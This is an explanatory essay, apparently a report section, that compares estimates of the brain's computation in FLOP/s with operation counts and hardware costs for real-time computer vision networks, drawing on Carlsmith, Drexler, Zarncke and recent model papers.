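Updating every synapse each millisecond means a thousand updates per second, whereas Carlsmith's method counts at most one spike per second. This alone increases the computation for synapses by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Some brain simulations work this way, but others update a synapse only when a spike reaches it. The extra updates are necessary only if what happens at a synapse between spikes matters to the task. That could be true of learning, since some forms of it depend on differences of a few milliseconds in spike timing.

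Dendrites could raise the estimate much further, because when several inputs arrive close together on the same branch, their combined effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Carlsmith's project, argued that this can't add much computation, because dendrites form a tree. Adding up a neuron's inputs takes 1,000 FLOPs if it has 1,000 of them, and deciding whether to fire takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies a 10-FLOP operation to the sum, the total is only 1,120. Since a tree can't have more of these 10-FLOP operations than inputs, the total can rise by a factor of 11 at most.

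This comparison assumes that the model adds up all 1,000 inputs at every step. If each synapse receives one spike per second, the neuron receives an average of one spike per millisecond, and adding it takes one FLOP. A hundred branches that each perform a 10-FLOP operation every millisecond would then require a thousand times as many FLOPs as the additions. The total would be 1e6 FLOP/s per neuron and 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain, which is still within Carlsmith's range.

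The strongest evidence for a much higher figure comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a single pyramidal cell. Given random inputs at the cell's 1,278 synapses, the network predicted its spikes to the millisecond and accounted for 94.6% of the variance in its voltage. It needed seven layers with 128 channels each to do so. By Carlsmith's estimate, the first layer performs

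1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million MACs

for each simulated millisecond, and the other six perform about 3.4 million between them. The total is roughly 1e7 MACs or 2e7 FLOPs per millisecond, which is 2e10 FLOP/s for one neuron. Much of the difficulty comes from one kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor. When the researchers removed its effects from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

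Scaling this to 1e11 neurons gives 2e21 FLOP/s, but that total counts every neuron as a large cortical cell. About half of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have comparatively few synapses. Applying the figure only to the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex gives 3e20 FLOP/s.

That would still be thousands of times the top of Carlsmith's range, but he gives the result limited weight. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough. Theirs also reproduced the cell's voltage and the exact timing of its spikes, and a task may not require either. A system that takes a lot of computation to predict also does not necessarily do that much useful computation itself. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, but a hurricane can't be used as one. The researchers proposed testing their view by teaching a single pyramidal cell to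 do something a network of this kind can do, such as recognise handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that one cell could do this.

Another reason for caution is that the network imitates a simulation of a neuron. Neuroscientists don't know how closely such simulations match real cells, because they can't control or record all of a neuron's inputs at once. The result is therefore good evidence of how hard the simulation is to compress, but weaker evidence about the neuron itself.

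Carlsmith interviewed more than 30 experts. In his own judgement, 1e15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s would be needed was under 10%, partly because of physical limits on how much computing the brain's energy supply could support. He warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole.

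### Why less might be enough

Carlsmith found the arguments for lower figures more convincing than those for higher ones. Many neurons seem to carry much the same information. A single neuron is noisy, and a group can represent a quantity more reliably than one cell. Digital computers don't have this noise, so a program could store the quantity once. Carlsmith cites Wärnberg and Kumar (2017), who describe recordings in which about ten variables capture most of the activity of a local network of several thousand neurons.

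As a rough illustration, suppose that ten variables could replace every thousand neurons in the brain. The whole brain would then need 1e9 variables. Updating each one 100 times a second, with one FLOP per update, would take only 1e11 FLOP/s. But the update might well be more complicated, and at 1,000 FLOPs each the total would be 1e14 FLOP/s, so a model with few variables could still need a lot of computation. The laboratory tasks that animals perform during recordings are also very simple, so the same neurons might need more variables to describe what they do in ordinary life.

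Leaving out whole regions of the brain would reduce the computation less. A few people are born without a cerebellum, and the intelligence of some is reportedly only mildly affected. But the cerebellum has 80% of the brain's neurons, so leaving it out cuts the computation for firing decisions only fivefold, and probably cuts the computation for synapses by less. Carlsmith's figure also has to cover tasks that need fine control of the hands.

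Applying the same method to a computer chip shows how far a count of parts can overshoot. The V100, a processor made by Nvidia for AI, has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might allow one FLOP for each transistor at each tick:

2e10 transistors × 1e9 ticks per second = 2e19 FLOP/s

The chip's actual capacity is about 1e14 FLOP/s, so the count is too high by a factor of 200,000. The main reason is that a single multiplication uses thousands of transistors, while many others store data, move it or control the rest.

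A simulation of the 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, had the same problem. The original chip ran at about 1 megahertz. The simulation modeled each transistor and ran at 1 kilohertz on a computer with a clock speed of about 1 gigahertz, so simulating each clock cycle of the old chip took a million cycles of the new one. An account that Carlsmith quotes rates the newer computer as perhaps two million times faster than the original. By that estimate, the simulation used two billion times as much computing as the original chip needed for the same work.

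It would be wrong to correct the brain estimates by the same factor. Dividing Carlsmith's range by 200,000 gives 5e7 to 5e11 FLOP/s, and the low end is a twentieth of Moravec's estimate for the retina alone. Nobody knows how many spikes go into a useful step of the brain's computation, whereas engineers know how many transistors go into a multiplication. Finding out may be hard even with perfect data. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, in which they could observe and change anything. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processed information.

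Counting at the wrong level can also make an estimate too low. If someone estimated a computer's work by allowing one FLOP for each message it exchanged over a network, a machine that spent an hour on a calculation and then sent a single number would appear to have done almost nothing. Counting spikes would similarly miss computation if much of it happens inside neurons or synapses and only the results emerge as spikes. The chip comparison is therefore a good reason to doubt any count of parts, but a weak reason to think the true figure for the brain is lower.

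### How independent the estimates are

Carlsmith lists nine earlier estimates that multiply a number of synapses by a firing rate, with results from about 1e12 to 1e17 operations per second. All nine use the same method and differ mainly in their inputs, so they are not independent evidence. Merkle, in the paper that contains his retina estimate, multiplied 1e15 synapses by 10 spikes per second to get 1e16. In 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 5e14 synapses, 100 spikes per second and 5 bits per spike, which gives 2.5e17. If both had used one spike per second, their results would have been 1e15 and 2.5e15. New measurements of firing rates or synapses would improve all of these estimates, but none of the estimates tests whether counting spikes is the right approach.

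Anders Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, asked instead how much computing it would take to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. Their figures start at 1e15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons and reach 1e43 for one that follows single molecules. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a summary of published estimates by a research group that studies the future of AI, gives their figures for the three levels that participants in a workshop thought most plausible:

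- 1e18 for a network of spiking neurons;
- 1e22 for a model that includes the electrical behaviour of each cell in detail;
- 1e25 for one that also includes the cell's metabolism.

These figures estimate the computing needed for different models, so the gap between them doesn't measure uncertainty about the brain as Carlsmith's range does. The workshop's preference for the more detailed levels was the opinion of people already interested in copying brains. An emulation also has to reproduce a particular brain's workings, which may take far more detail than performing the same tasks. Even the figure of 1e18 is uncertain. Carlsmith points out that it seems inconsistent with the method used for the other levels, which would multiply 1e15 synapses by 10 FLOPs and 1,000 steps per second to give 1e19.

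AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* tries to avoid FLOPs by measuring communication. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, a measure for supercomputers that have to search a huge network of points joined by links, or edges. The computer starts from one point and follows the links outwards until it has reached every point it can, and its score is the number of links it follows per second. This tests how fast it can move data, which often limits large computers more than arithmetic does. In the brain, the equivalent of following a link is a spike crossing a synapse:

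1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS

The best supercomputer in November 2014 scored 2.3e13, just inside this range. But the test's networks averaged 32 links per point, while a neuron has several thousand synapses, so equal scores may not mean equal ability to run a model of the brain.

AI Impacts also converted the result to FLOP/s. Eight supercomputers had a typical ratio of 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform 9e15 to 3.4e17 FLOP/s. This estimate is not independent of Carlsmith's range, because it starts from almost the same number of spikes through synapses, and his firing rates draw partly on AI Impacts' own review. It adds only the ratio, about 500 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, which depends on how engineers balanced arithmetic and communication in those few machines. If they had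 fitted twice as many arithmetic units and left the wiring alone, the estimate for the brain would have doubled.

Large simulations provide a different kind of evidence because they involve running real software. In 2009 Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, who had simulated networks on the scale of a cat's cortex, estimated that a human-scale version would need more than 1e18 FLOP/s to run in real time. Izhikevich estimated that his own model would need about a million processors running at 384 gigahertz, or 4e17 clock ticks per second. Henry Markram, who led efforts to simulate the brain in detail, gave 1e18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation and later 4e29 for one that included every molecule. These are estimates of the computing needed to run a particular kind of model. They can't establish that the model is detailed enough, or more detailed than necessary, unless the model also does something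 the brain does.

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. At the Hodgkin-Huxley rate of 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, simulating all of them would take less than 4e8 FLOP/s, which an ordinary laptop can easily provide. Yet as of Carlsmith's report in 2020, no simulation of even such a small nervous system had reproduced the worm's behavior across a wide range of situations. Researchers lacked measurements of what each cell does with its inputs.

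## What real-time vision costs on today's hardware

Researchers know exactly what each unit of an artificial neural network computes, so they can count the network's operations from the sizes of its layers, without running it. In most vision networks, nearly all of these operations take place in convolution layers, attention layers, and simpler layers that also multiply inputs by weights.

### Counting the operations in a layer

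A convolution layer slides small grids of weights, or filters, across an image. The Sobel filter works like this too, but a person chose its weights, while a network learns them in training. The layer also handles many versions of the image at once. Each version, or channel, records how strongly one feature appears at each point. To make one output channel, the layer filters every input channel and adds up the results. With K-by-K filters and an output H points high and W points wide, it performs

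H × W × K² × input channels × output channels

MACs. A layer that turns 64 channels into another 64 with 3-by-3 filters, at 56 by 56 points, therefore needs

56 × 56 × 9 × 64 × 64 = 1.16e8 MACs

or 2.3e8 FLOPs. That is 36,864 MACs at each point, compared with 18 for the Sobel filter, and a network may have dozens of such layers. Many small networks use depthwise convolution instead, which filters each channel separately. In this example it would need only 1.8e6 MACs, a sixty-fourth as many, though another layer usually has to mix the channels afterwards.

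Attention is the main operation of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers, or token. Attention then lets every token draw information from every other. For n tokens of d numbers each, the layer performs about

4nd² + 2n²d MACs

The first term covers four multiplications of each token by a d-by-d grid of weights. The second covers comparing every token with every other and combining their contents according to the results. A standard vision transformer cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and uses 768 numbers for each. One attention layer then needs

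4 × 196 × 768² + 2 × 196² × 768 = 4.6e8 + 0.6e8 = 5.2e8 MACs

or about 1e9 FLOPs.

The computation needed for convolution grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The 2025 paper *LSNet* gives 4.1 billion operations for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on an image 224 pixels on each side, and 21.4 billion at 512 pixels. Pixels and operations both increase by a factor of 5.2. Attention computation grows faster because of the n² in the second term. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the transformer has 4,096 tokens, 21 times as many as at 224 by 224, and the attention layer needs 3.5e10 MACs, 68 times as many.

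The counts for ResNet-50 are in multiply-accumulates (MACs), each of which is two floating-point operations, so running it on live video at 30 frames per second takes 2.5e11 FLOP/s for the smaller images and 1.3e12 FLOP/s for the larger ones.

### What current models need

Classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, need the least computation. Researchers usually test them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and report how often the network's first choice is right (top-1 accuracy). *Beyond MACs* (Nottebaum, Dunnhofer and Micheloni, 2026) presents a family of classifiers called LowFormer and reports their MACs. *LSNet* reports FLOPs, but these also appear to be MACs, because it gives 1.3 billion for a network called RepViT-M1.1, which *Beyond MACs* lists at 1.338 billion MACs.

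Detectors must also locate each object. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes five sizes of a detector that draws boxes around everyday objects. Their scores on the COCO test images are mean average precision (mAP) out of 100, which measures how well a detector finds objects, names them and places the boxes. The operation counts seem to be true FLOPs, because Ultralytics's public code doubles the number of MACs. If they are MACs, they need doubling too.

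Segmentation assigns every pixel to a category, such as road or sky. Its usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), measures how well the predicted areas overlap the true ones. The count for LSNet-B covers only the main network, not the layers that turn its output into a segmentation map, so the full model requires more computation.

Optical flow measures how far each point has moved between two frames. One common design divides both frames into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and compares every patch in one with every patch in the other. A frame of 640 by 480 pixels has 4,800 patches, and if the network describes each with 256 numbers, the comparisons take

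4,800 × 4,800 × 256 = 5.9e9 MACs

or 1.2e10 FLOPs. This leaves out the layers that describe the patches and refine the result.

Vision-language models answer questions about images or describe them in words. They turn each frame into tokens and pass these to a language model, which performs roughly two FLOPs per parameter (a trained weight) for each token. *FOCUS* (2026) puts the number of tokens at hundreds per frame. At 300, a model with eight billion parameters, such as Qwen3-VL-8B, needs

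2 × 8e9 × 300 = 4.8e12 FLOPs per frame.

A much smaller model can describe a live scene. *You Only Look Multiple Times* (Ben Abbes, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduces YoloMT, which has 450 million parameters and writes a caption every second. For each caption, its language model of about 350 million parameters processes 320 image tokens and generates perhaps 50 text tokens, which takes 2.6e11 FLOPs. Encoding the new frame adds about 5e10, assuming the image encoder has 100 million parameters and processes 256 patches. The total is about 3e11 FLOPs per caption.

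| Task and model | Resolution (pixels) | Basis of count | FLOPs per frame | Frames per second | FLOP/s | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, LSNet-T | 224 × 224 | MACs, doubled | 6e8 | 30 | 1.8e10 | 74.9% top-1 |
| Classification, LowFormer-B3 | 224 × 224 | MACs, doubled | 1.2e10 | 30 | 3.7e11 | 83.6% top-1 |
| Detection, YOLO26n | 640 × 640 | FLOPs | 5.4e9 | 30 | 1.6e11 | 40.9 mAP |
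| Detection, YOLO26x | 640 × 640 | FLOPs | 1.9e11 | 30 | 5.8e12 | 57.5 mAP |
| Segmentation, LSNet-B | 512 × 512 | MACs, doubled | 1.2e10 | 30 | 3.7e11 | 43.0 mIoU |
| Optical flow, comparisons only | 640 × 480 | Calculated above | 1.2e10 | 30 | 3.5e11 | – |
| Video questions, Qwen3-VL-8B | About 300 tokens | Calculated above | 5e12 | 1 | 5e12 | 61.6% correct |
| Live captions, YoloMT | 256 × 256 | Calculated above | 3e11 | 1 | 3e11 | 72% to 93% of its teacher's score |

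The accuracy scores measure different things, so they are comparable only within a task. *GTR* (2026) reports a newer detector that scores 59.4 on the COCO images, slightly above YOLO26x. YoloMT was trained on captions from a larger model, and its score measures how closely the facts in its captions match the larger model's, as a percentage of the larger model's agreement with itself. It scored 72% on one set of videos and 93% on another. Because the score is based on agreement with the larger model, it is a poor measure of mistakes that both models make.

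The two language-based systems also process far less of the video than the detectors do. At 30 frames per second, Qwen3-VL-8B would need about 1.4e14 FLOP/s. *StreamingVLM* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a model that can process at most eight frames per second in real time on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. *Foresight* (2026) lists scores of 93.2% for humans and 61.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about what is happening in a video at that moment. The people watched the videos at full frame rate and the model received one frame per second, so more frames might narrow the gap. Qwen3-VL-8B is also fairly small, and larger models may do better.

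### Why a chip's rating is not the cost of vision

The Jetson TX2 is a small computer that Nvidia launched in 2017 for robots and drones. It is rated at about 1.3e12 FLOP/s at half precision, which it would reach only if every arithmetic circuit were busy on every clock cycle. LowFormer-B1, a classifier that needs 2.8e9 FLOPs per image, takes 11.7 milliseconds to process one on the TX2, according to Nottebaum and colleagues. That works out to 2.4e11 FLOP/s, or 18% of the rating, a share called the utilisation. If the test used 32-bit numbers, for which the rating is half as high, utilisation was 36%.

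At 30 frames per second, the same classifier needs 8.5e10 FLOP/s, and the computer is idle almost two-thirds of the time. Treating the computer's rated capacity as the computing its vision needs would therefore give an estimate sixteen times too high. A robot's builders may want the spare capacity for other programs or for a larger network later.

Utilisation also differs between networks that do the same job. BiFormer-S is slightly more accurate than LowFormer-B3 (83.8% compared with 83.6%) and performs a quarter fewer MACs, yet it takes 130 milliseconds on the Jetson, while LowFormer-B3 takes 33. MAC counts therefore predict speed poorly between networks of different designs, though Nottebaum and colleagues found that MAC counts predict it well within the same family.

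Moving data often limits a network's speed. In the convolution example, the ordinary layer uses each input number in about 576 MACs, while the depthwise layer uses it in only 9 before the processor has to fetch another. Nottebaum and colleagues built small test networks of both kinds. On the Jetson, one with depthwise layers took 8.0 milliseconds for 104 million MACs, while one with ordinary layers took 4.3 milliseconds for 1,710 million. On a desktop graphics processor, which can fetch data much faster, the depthwise network was quicker.

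Writing a caption uses an especially small fraction of a chip's rated speed. YoloMT runs on a T4, an Nvidia chip rated at 6.5e13 FLOP/s at half precision. Producing one token takes about 7e8 FLOPs, which the chip could in principle finish in 0.01 milliseconds. But it must also read all 350 million weights from memory, or 7e8 bytes at 16 bits each. The T4's memory supplies about 3.2e11 bytes per second, so this takes 2.2 milliseconds, about 200 times as long as the arithmetic. Processing the prompt is much more efficient because the chip can process up to 115 tokens each time it reads the weights.

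A chip also needs enough parallel work to keep it busy. Nottebaum and colleagues timed attention on grids of 8 by 8 and 64 by 64 tokens, with 128 numbers per token. By the formula above, the larger grid needs 870 times as many MACs. Running time grew 442-fold on the Jetson and 2,232-fold on the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobby computer. On a desktop graphics processor it grew only 28-fold, probably because the small grid left most of the chip idle. YOLO26 shows the same effect on the T4. The largest version takes 11.8 milliseconds per image and reaches 25% of the chip's rating, while the smallest takes 1.7 milliseconds and reaches 5%.

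A chip's rated speed is higher at lower precision. The T4 can perform about 8e12 operations per second with 32-bit numbers, 6.5e13 with 16-bit numbers and 1.3e14 with 8-bit numbers. The network still performs the same number of operations but moves less data for each, and the rounding can make its answers less accurate. According to *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (2026), papers on efficient detectors often measure speed at 16 bits but accuracy at 32, so the published speed and accuracy may belong to two slightly different programs. Timings may also leave out decoding the image and moving it to the chip.

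### Keeping up with the camera

Throughput is the number of images a system can process per second, while latency is the time it takes to process one. A graphics processor has its highest throughput on large batches, and Nottebaum and colleagues used batches of 200. A camera running at 30 frames per second takes almost seven seconds to fill such a batch, so a robot normally has to process each image on its own. LowFormer-B0 has almost the same accuracy as another classifier, MobileOne-S3. In batches, LowFormer-B0 processes 5,988 images per second and MobileOne-S3 processes 2,433, but LowFormer-B0 is slower on a single image, taking 2.9 milliseconds compared with 1.0 for MobileOne-S3.

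At 30 frames per second, a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds. As *CASA* (2025) notes, a model that takes longer than the interval between frames falls further and further behind. At 40 milliseconds per frame, it falls nearly 7 milliseconds further behind with each frame, which adds up to 12 seconds over a minute of video. It can avoid this by skipping frames, but may then miss something. The smallest YOLO26 takes 38.9 milliseconds on an ordinary server processor, slightly too slow for 30 frames per second, but it keeps up easily on the T4.

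*Spool* (2026) lists three requirements for live video services: quick answers, enough speed to keep up with the frames, and high throughput at low cost when many people use the service. YoloMT meets the first two for a single video by spreading the work on each caption over the following second. It encodes the image when the first frame arrives, reads the prompt in chunks during the next few frames, and then produces four tokens per frame until the caption is complete. For 99% of frames, the work takes less than 12.7 milliseconds.

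### Doing less work

The simplest way to save operations is to use a smaller network. The medium version of YOLO26 performs 65% fewer operations than the largest, and its score drops from 57.5 to 53.1. The smallest performs 92% fewer operations than the medium version and scores 12.2 points lower. Designers can sometimes remove a component with little effect on the score. An earlier version, YOLO11, used 16 numbers to describe the position of each edge of a box. Predicting the position directly cut the operations of the smallest YOLO11 by 20%. In the next size up, it lowered the score by 0.6 points, which Jocher and colleagues recovered through other changes.

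Pruning removes weights or tokens that contribute little to the result. *BlocksecRT-DETR* (2026) describes a detector for traffic cameras that keeps 128 of its 256 tokens. This cut operations by 48% in the part of the network that processes the tokens, but by only 18% in the whole network. The time per image fell by 15%, from 42.8 to 36.2 milliseconds. In the paper's results, accuracy dropped from 94.1 to 89.2 on a more lenient version of the mAP score, although the paper claims that accuracy did not suffer.

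Most of a video frame usually repeats the one before it, so a program can save work by reusing earlier results. YoloMT encodes each frame once, shrinks the result from 64 tokens to 16, and keeps it for the next 16 captions. Encoding all 17 frames again for every caption, and reading 64 tokens per frame, would take about 1.7e12 FLOPs per caption instead of 3e11. Other methods merge tokens that hardly change between frames, but *FOCUS* points out that they still run the model on every frame they sample. In the tests *FOCUS* reports, a model that already had information about the scene produced shorter answers, which cut the time per call by up to 41%.

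The human eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze, and some networks imitate this. *FOVI* (2026) presents a transformer that assigns more tokens to the centre of gaze and fewer to the edges. The network in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) instead uses a coarse view of the image to choose which tokens to process. In the transformer described earlier, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels produces 4,096 tokens, and the attention layer needs 3.5e10 MACs. A coarse version of the whole image at 256 by 256 pixels, plus one sharp patch of the same size, produces 512 tokens and needs 1.6e9 MACs, a 22-fold reduction for a single glance. The reduction is smaller for tasks that require detail all over the image, because they need many glances.

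Event cameras save work at the sensor. As *PowerYOLO* (2024) explains, each pixel sends data only when its brightness changes. An ordinary program could find the changes in a million-pixel video by subtracting successive frames, at three operations per pixel:

3 × 1e6 × 30 = 9e7 operations per second

This is less than a thousandth of what YOLO26n needs, so an event camera saves much computation only if the later stages also do less when little has changed, which they often don't. *PowerYOLO* collects the events from each 10-millisecond period into an ordinary image, and a standard network then performs the same number of operations however few pixels have changed. *Scalable Event-Based Video Streaming for Machines with MoQ* (2025) notes that graphics processors require a conversion like this, and that many systems described as real-time update only 20 to 100 times per second, although the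 camera can time events to a millionth of a second.

*Self-Supervised Event Representations* (2025) describes a chip that processes each event as it arrives, in 80 to 160 billionths of a second. Detectors that used its output scored 2.4% and 0.6% higher on two sets of recordings than detectors that combined events in simpler ways. Processing events individually can therefore reduce delay and improve accuracy, but these results don't show that the whole system performs fewer operations.

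### How far the cost per image has fallen

The number of operations needed to classify an image at a given accuracy fell steeply in the 2010s. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) collected figures for networks from 2012 onwards, counting each MAC as two FLOPs. The table uses some of these figures, along with doubled figures from *LSNet* for the last two networks. All rows except the last are included for historical comparison.

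| Year | Network | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | FLOPs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 56.5% | 1.4e9 |
| 2014 | VGG-16 | 71.6% | 3.1e10 |
| 2015 | ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 7.6e9 |
| 2017 | MobileNet | 70.6% | 1.1e9 |
| 2019 | MobileNetV3-L | 75.2% | 4e8 |
| 2025 | LSNet-T | 74.9% | 6e8 |

The number of operations needed to run a network with about 75% accuracy fell roughly 19-fold between 2015 and 2019. MobileNetV3-L was more accurate than VGG-16 with less than a seventieth of the operations. It also needed less than a third as many as AlexNet, which was far less accurate. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports a larger reduction, 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, in the computation needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy.

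LSNet-T needs slightly more operations than MobileNetV3-L did six years earlier, so the number of operations needed at this accuracy seems to have stopped falling. Speed has still improved. On the same graphics processor, LSNet-T handles 14,708 images per second, compared with 7,921 for MobileNetV3-L.

Some of the earlier fall came from better training, which can raise a network's accuracy without changing its operations per image. With a newer training method, ResNet-50 reaches 78.8% accuracy in *LSNet*'s comparison, up from 75.3% in 2015. But the computation per image rose for the most accurate networks. In 2021, the most accurate network in Desislavov and colleagues' collection reached 90.2% but needed 1.04e12 FLOPs per image, more than 700 times as many as AlexNet.

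## Image classifiers compared with the visual cortex

An image classifier performs a task that people also perform and that researchers can score, so it is a more natural match for the cortex than an edge filter. Dario Amodei suggested comparing such networks with V1, and Carlsmith developed the idea in his 2020 report. Eric Drexler and Gunnar Zarncke made similar calculations. All three calculations start from a network whose operations can be counted, but their estimates for the whole brain range from 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

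### From one classifier to the whole brain

Carlsmith used EfficientNet-B2, a convolutional network optimised to need few operations. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, report that the network needs 1.0e9 FLOPs per image and that the right category is among its five best guesses for 94.9% of the test photographs (its top-five accuracy). One person who labelled 1,500 ImageNet photographs under the same rule also scored 94.9%. Neuroscientists broadly agree that people can recognise about ten images per second, and at that rate the network needs 1e10 FLOP/s.

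V1 has about 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons. If it did nothing but classify images, and did so no better than EfficientNet-B2, the whole brain would need

1e10 / 0.03 = 3e11 FLOP/s to 1e10 / 0.003 = 3e12 FLOP/s.

The visual cortex as a whole has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, which gives 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP/s. All these results are below 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of the range Carlsmith estimated by counting synapses and spikes.

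He then makes two adjustments, which correspond to p and q in the formula for scaling up from one task. The first allows for everything else the cortex does. He calculates that classifiers might account for at least 7% of what V1 does, based on how well they predict recorded neurons, but he explores this only briefly and uses guesses between 1% of V1 and 10% of the visual cortex.

The other adjustment accounts for the extra computation a network would need to classify images as well as people do. A factor of 10 roughly covers resolution, since a typical classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers while each optic nerve has a million fibres. A factor of about 100 covers running BiT-L, a larger network that copes better with unfamiliar photographs. For the high estimate, Carlsmith adds another factor of 10, which he says he pulled out of thin air.

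| Estimate | Cortex used for the task | Share of the brain's neurons | Extra computation | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Middle | 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3e16 to 3e17 |

Together, the adjustments multiply the unadjusted result by 100 in the low estimate and by 100,000 in the high one. The resulting range of 1e13 to 3e17 almost coincides with the range from counting spikes, but this is weak support for either because the result depends mostly on guesses. Carlsmith trusts these figures even less than his mechanistic ones. Getting well above 1e17 FLOP/s requires assuming that EfficientNet-B2 uses about a thousandth of the computation needed to do the work of 1% of V1. He takes this as weak evidence that his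 mechanistic range is not far too low.

Other reasonable choices would raise or lower the starting figure. EfficientDet-D7, a detector that also locates the objects, needs about 3e11 FLOPs per image, or 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. The mechanistic method counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives, whereas a network's operation count includes many multiplications by zero. The chip company Cerebras estimated that these make up 50% to 98% of the total. Leaving them out would cut the starting figure by a factor of 2 to 50.

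### Drexler's comparison with a petaflop machine

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) asked whether a machine capable of 1e15 FLOP/s (one petaflop per second), which cost about $150,000 in 2017, has more computing capacity than a human brain. He compared the share of the machine that a task occupies with the share of the brain that a similar task occupies, to avoid assigning a number of FLOPs to a spike.

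For the brain, Drexler uses a measure called immediate neural activity, which he describes as informal. It covers all brain activity at a given moment that could contribute to performing a task, but leaves out the formation of long-term memories. He estimates it from the volume of the cortical areas involved and his own judgement of how much of their activity the task would need.

His visual example is Inception, a Google classifier that needs about 1e10 FLOP/s at ten images per second. That is 1/100,000 of the machine. He takes the visual cortex to be at least 10% of the brain and supposes that Inception's work would need 1% of it, or 1/1,000 of the brain's activity. The machine would then have

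(1/1,000) / (1/100,000) = 100 times the capacity of the brain

and the brain's capacity would be equivalent to 1e13 FLOP/s. This is the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and the main reason is that Drexler makes no allowance for a gap between the network's performance and a person's. With Carlsmith's middle allowance of 100 times, the brain and the machine would come out equal.

Drexler accepts that the share of the brain involved is ambiguous, but argues that a share above 0.1 or below 0.001 would be hard to defend for early visual processing of the sort convolutional networks do. Those limits give 1e11 to 1e13 FLOP/s for the brain, so his worked example already uses the value most favourable to the brain. If the brain matched the machine, Inception's work would occupy only 1/10,000 of the visual cortex.

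Drexler finds similar results for speech recognition and translation, which by his figures put the brain at 1e12 and 1e13 FLOP/s. But he chose the share of the brain used for each task himself, so the agreement between tasks mainly shows that his judgements are consistent. His limits also depend on that share being meaningful. Carlsmith's comparison with the wheelbarrow and the horse's legs challenges this assumption, and Drexler himself says that the overlap between network and cortex dwindles and disappears at higher levels of processing.

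Drexler and Carlsmith also measure the visual cortex differently. Drexler works from volumes and puts it at about 20% of the brain in one place and more than 10% in another, while Carlsmith's 1% to 10% is a share of neurons. The cortex has a much larger share of the brain's volume than of its neurons, so the figures may not conflict. Counts in chimpanzees suggest that Carlsmith's lower figure is too low even for neurons. If the human cortex has the same proportions, V2 alone would contain about 1.6e9 neurons, more than his lower figure for the whole visual cortex.

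### How the choice of network decides the answer

In *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, Zarncke made the comparison with a much larger network, CoAtNet-7, which combines convolution with attention. It needs 2.6e12 FLOPs per image. He gave V1 280 million neurons out of the brain's 86 billion, assumed ten images per second, and scaled up by neuron count:

2.6e12 × 10 × (86e9 / 280e6) = 8e15 FLOP/s.

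His table also gives V1 as 1% of the brain's volume. Scaling by volume would have given 2.6e15.

The same calculation gives 3e12 with EfficientNet-B2 in place of CoAtNet-7. The results differ only because CoAtNet-7 needs 2,600 times as many operations per image. The table repeats Zarncke's calculation for several networks, using operation counts and accuracies from Tan and Le and from *CoAtNet* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2021).

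| Network | Published FLOPs per image | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | Whole brain, scaled from V1 (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2 | 1.0e9 | 80.1% | 3e12 |
| CoAtNet-0 | 4.2e9 | 81.6% | 1e13 |
| CoAtNet-2 | 1.6e10 | 87.1% | 5e13 |
| CoAtNet-4 | 3.6e11 | 89.1% | 1e15 |
| CoAtNet-6 | 1.5e12 | 90.5% | 5e15 |
| CoAtNet-7 | 2.6e12 | 90.9% | 8e15 |
| ViT-G/14 | 5.2e12 | 90.5% | 2e16 |

CoAtNet-7 uses 2,600 times as many operations as EfficientNet-B2 and reduces the errors from about 20 photographs in a hundred to 9. Most of that improvement is already present in CoAtNet-2, which is 7 percentage points more accurate than EfficientNet-B2 and uses 16 times as many operations. CoAtNet-7 gains less than 4 more points over CoAtNet-2 with 165 times as many operations. ViT-G/14 needs more than three times as many operations as CoAtNet-6 and is no more accurate.

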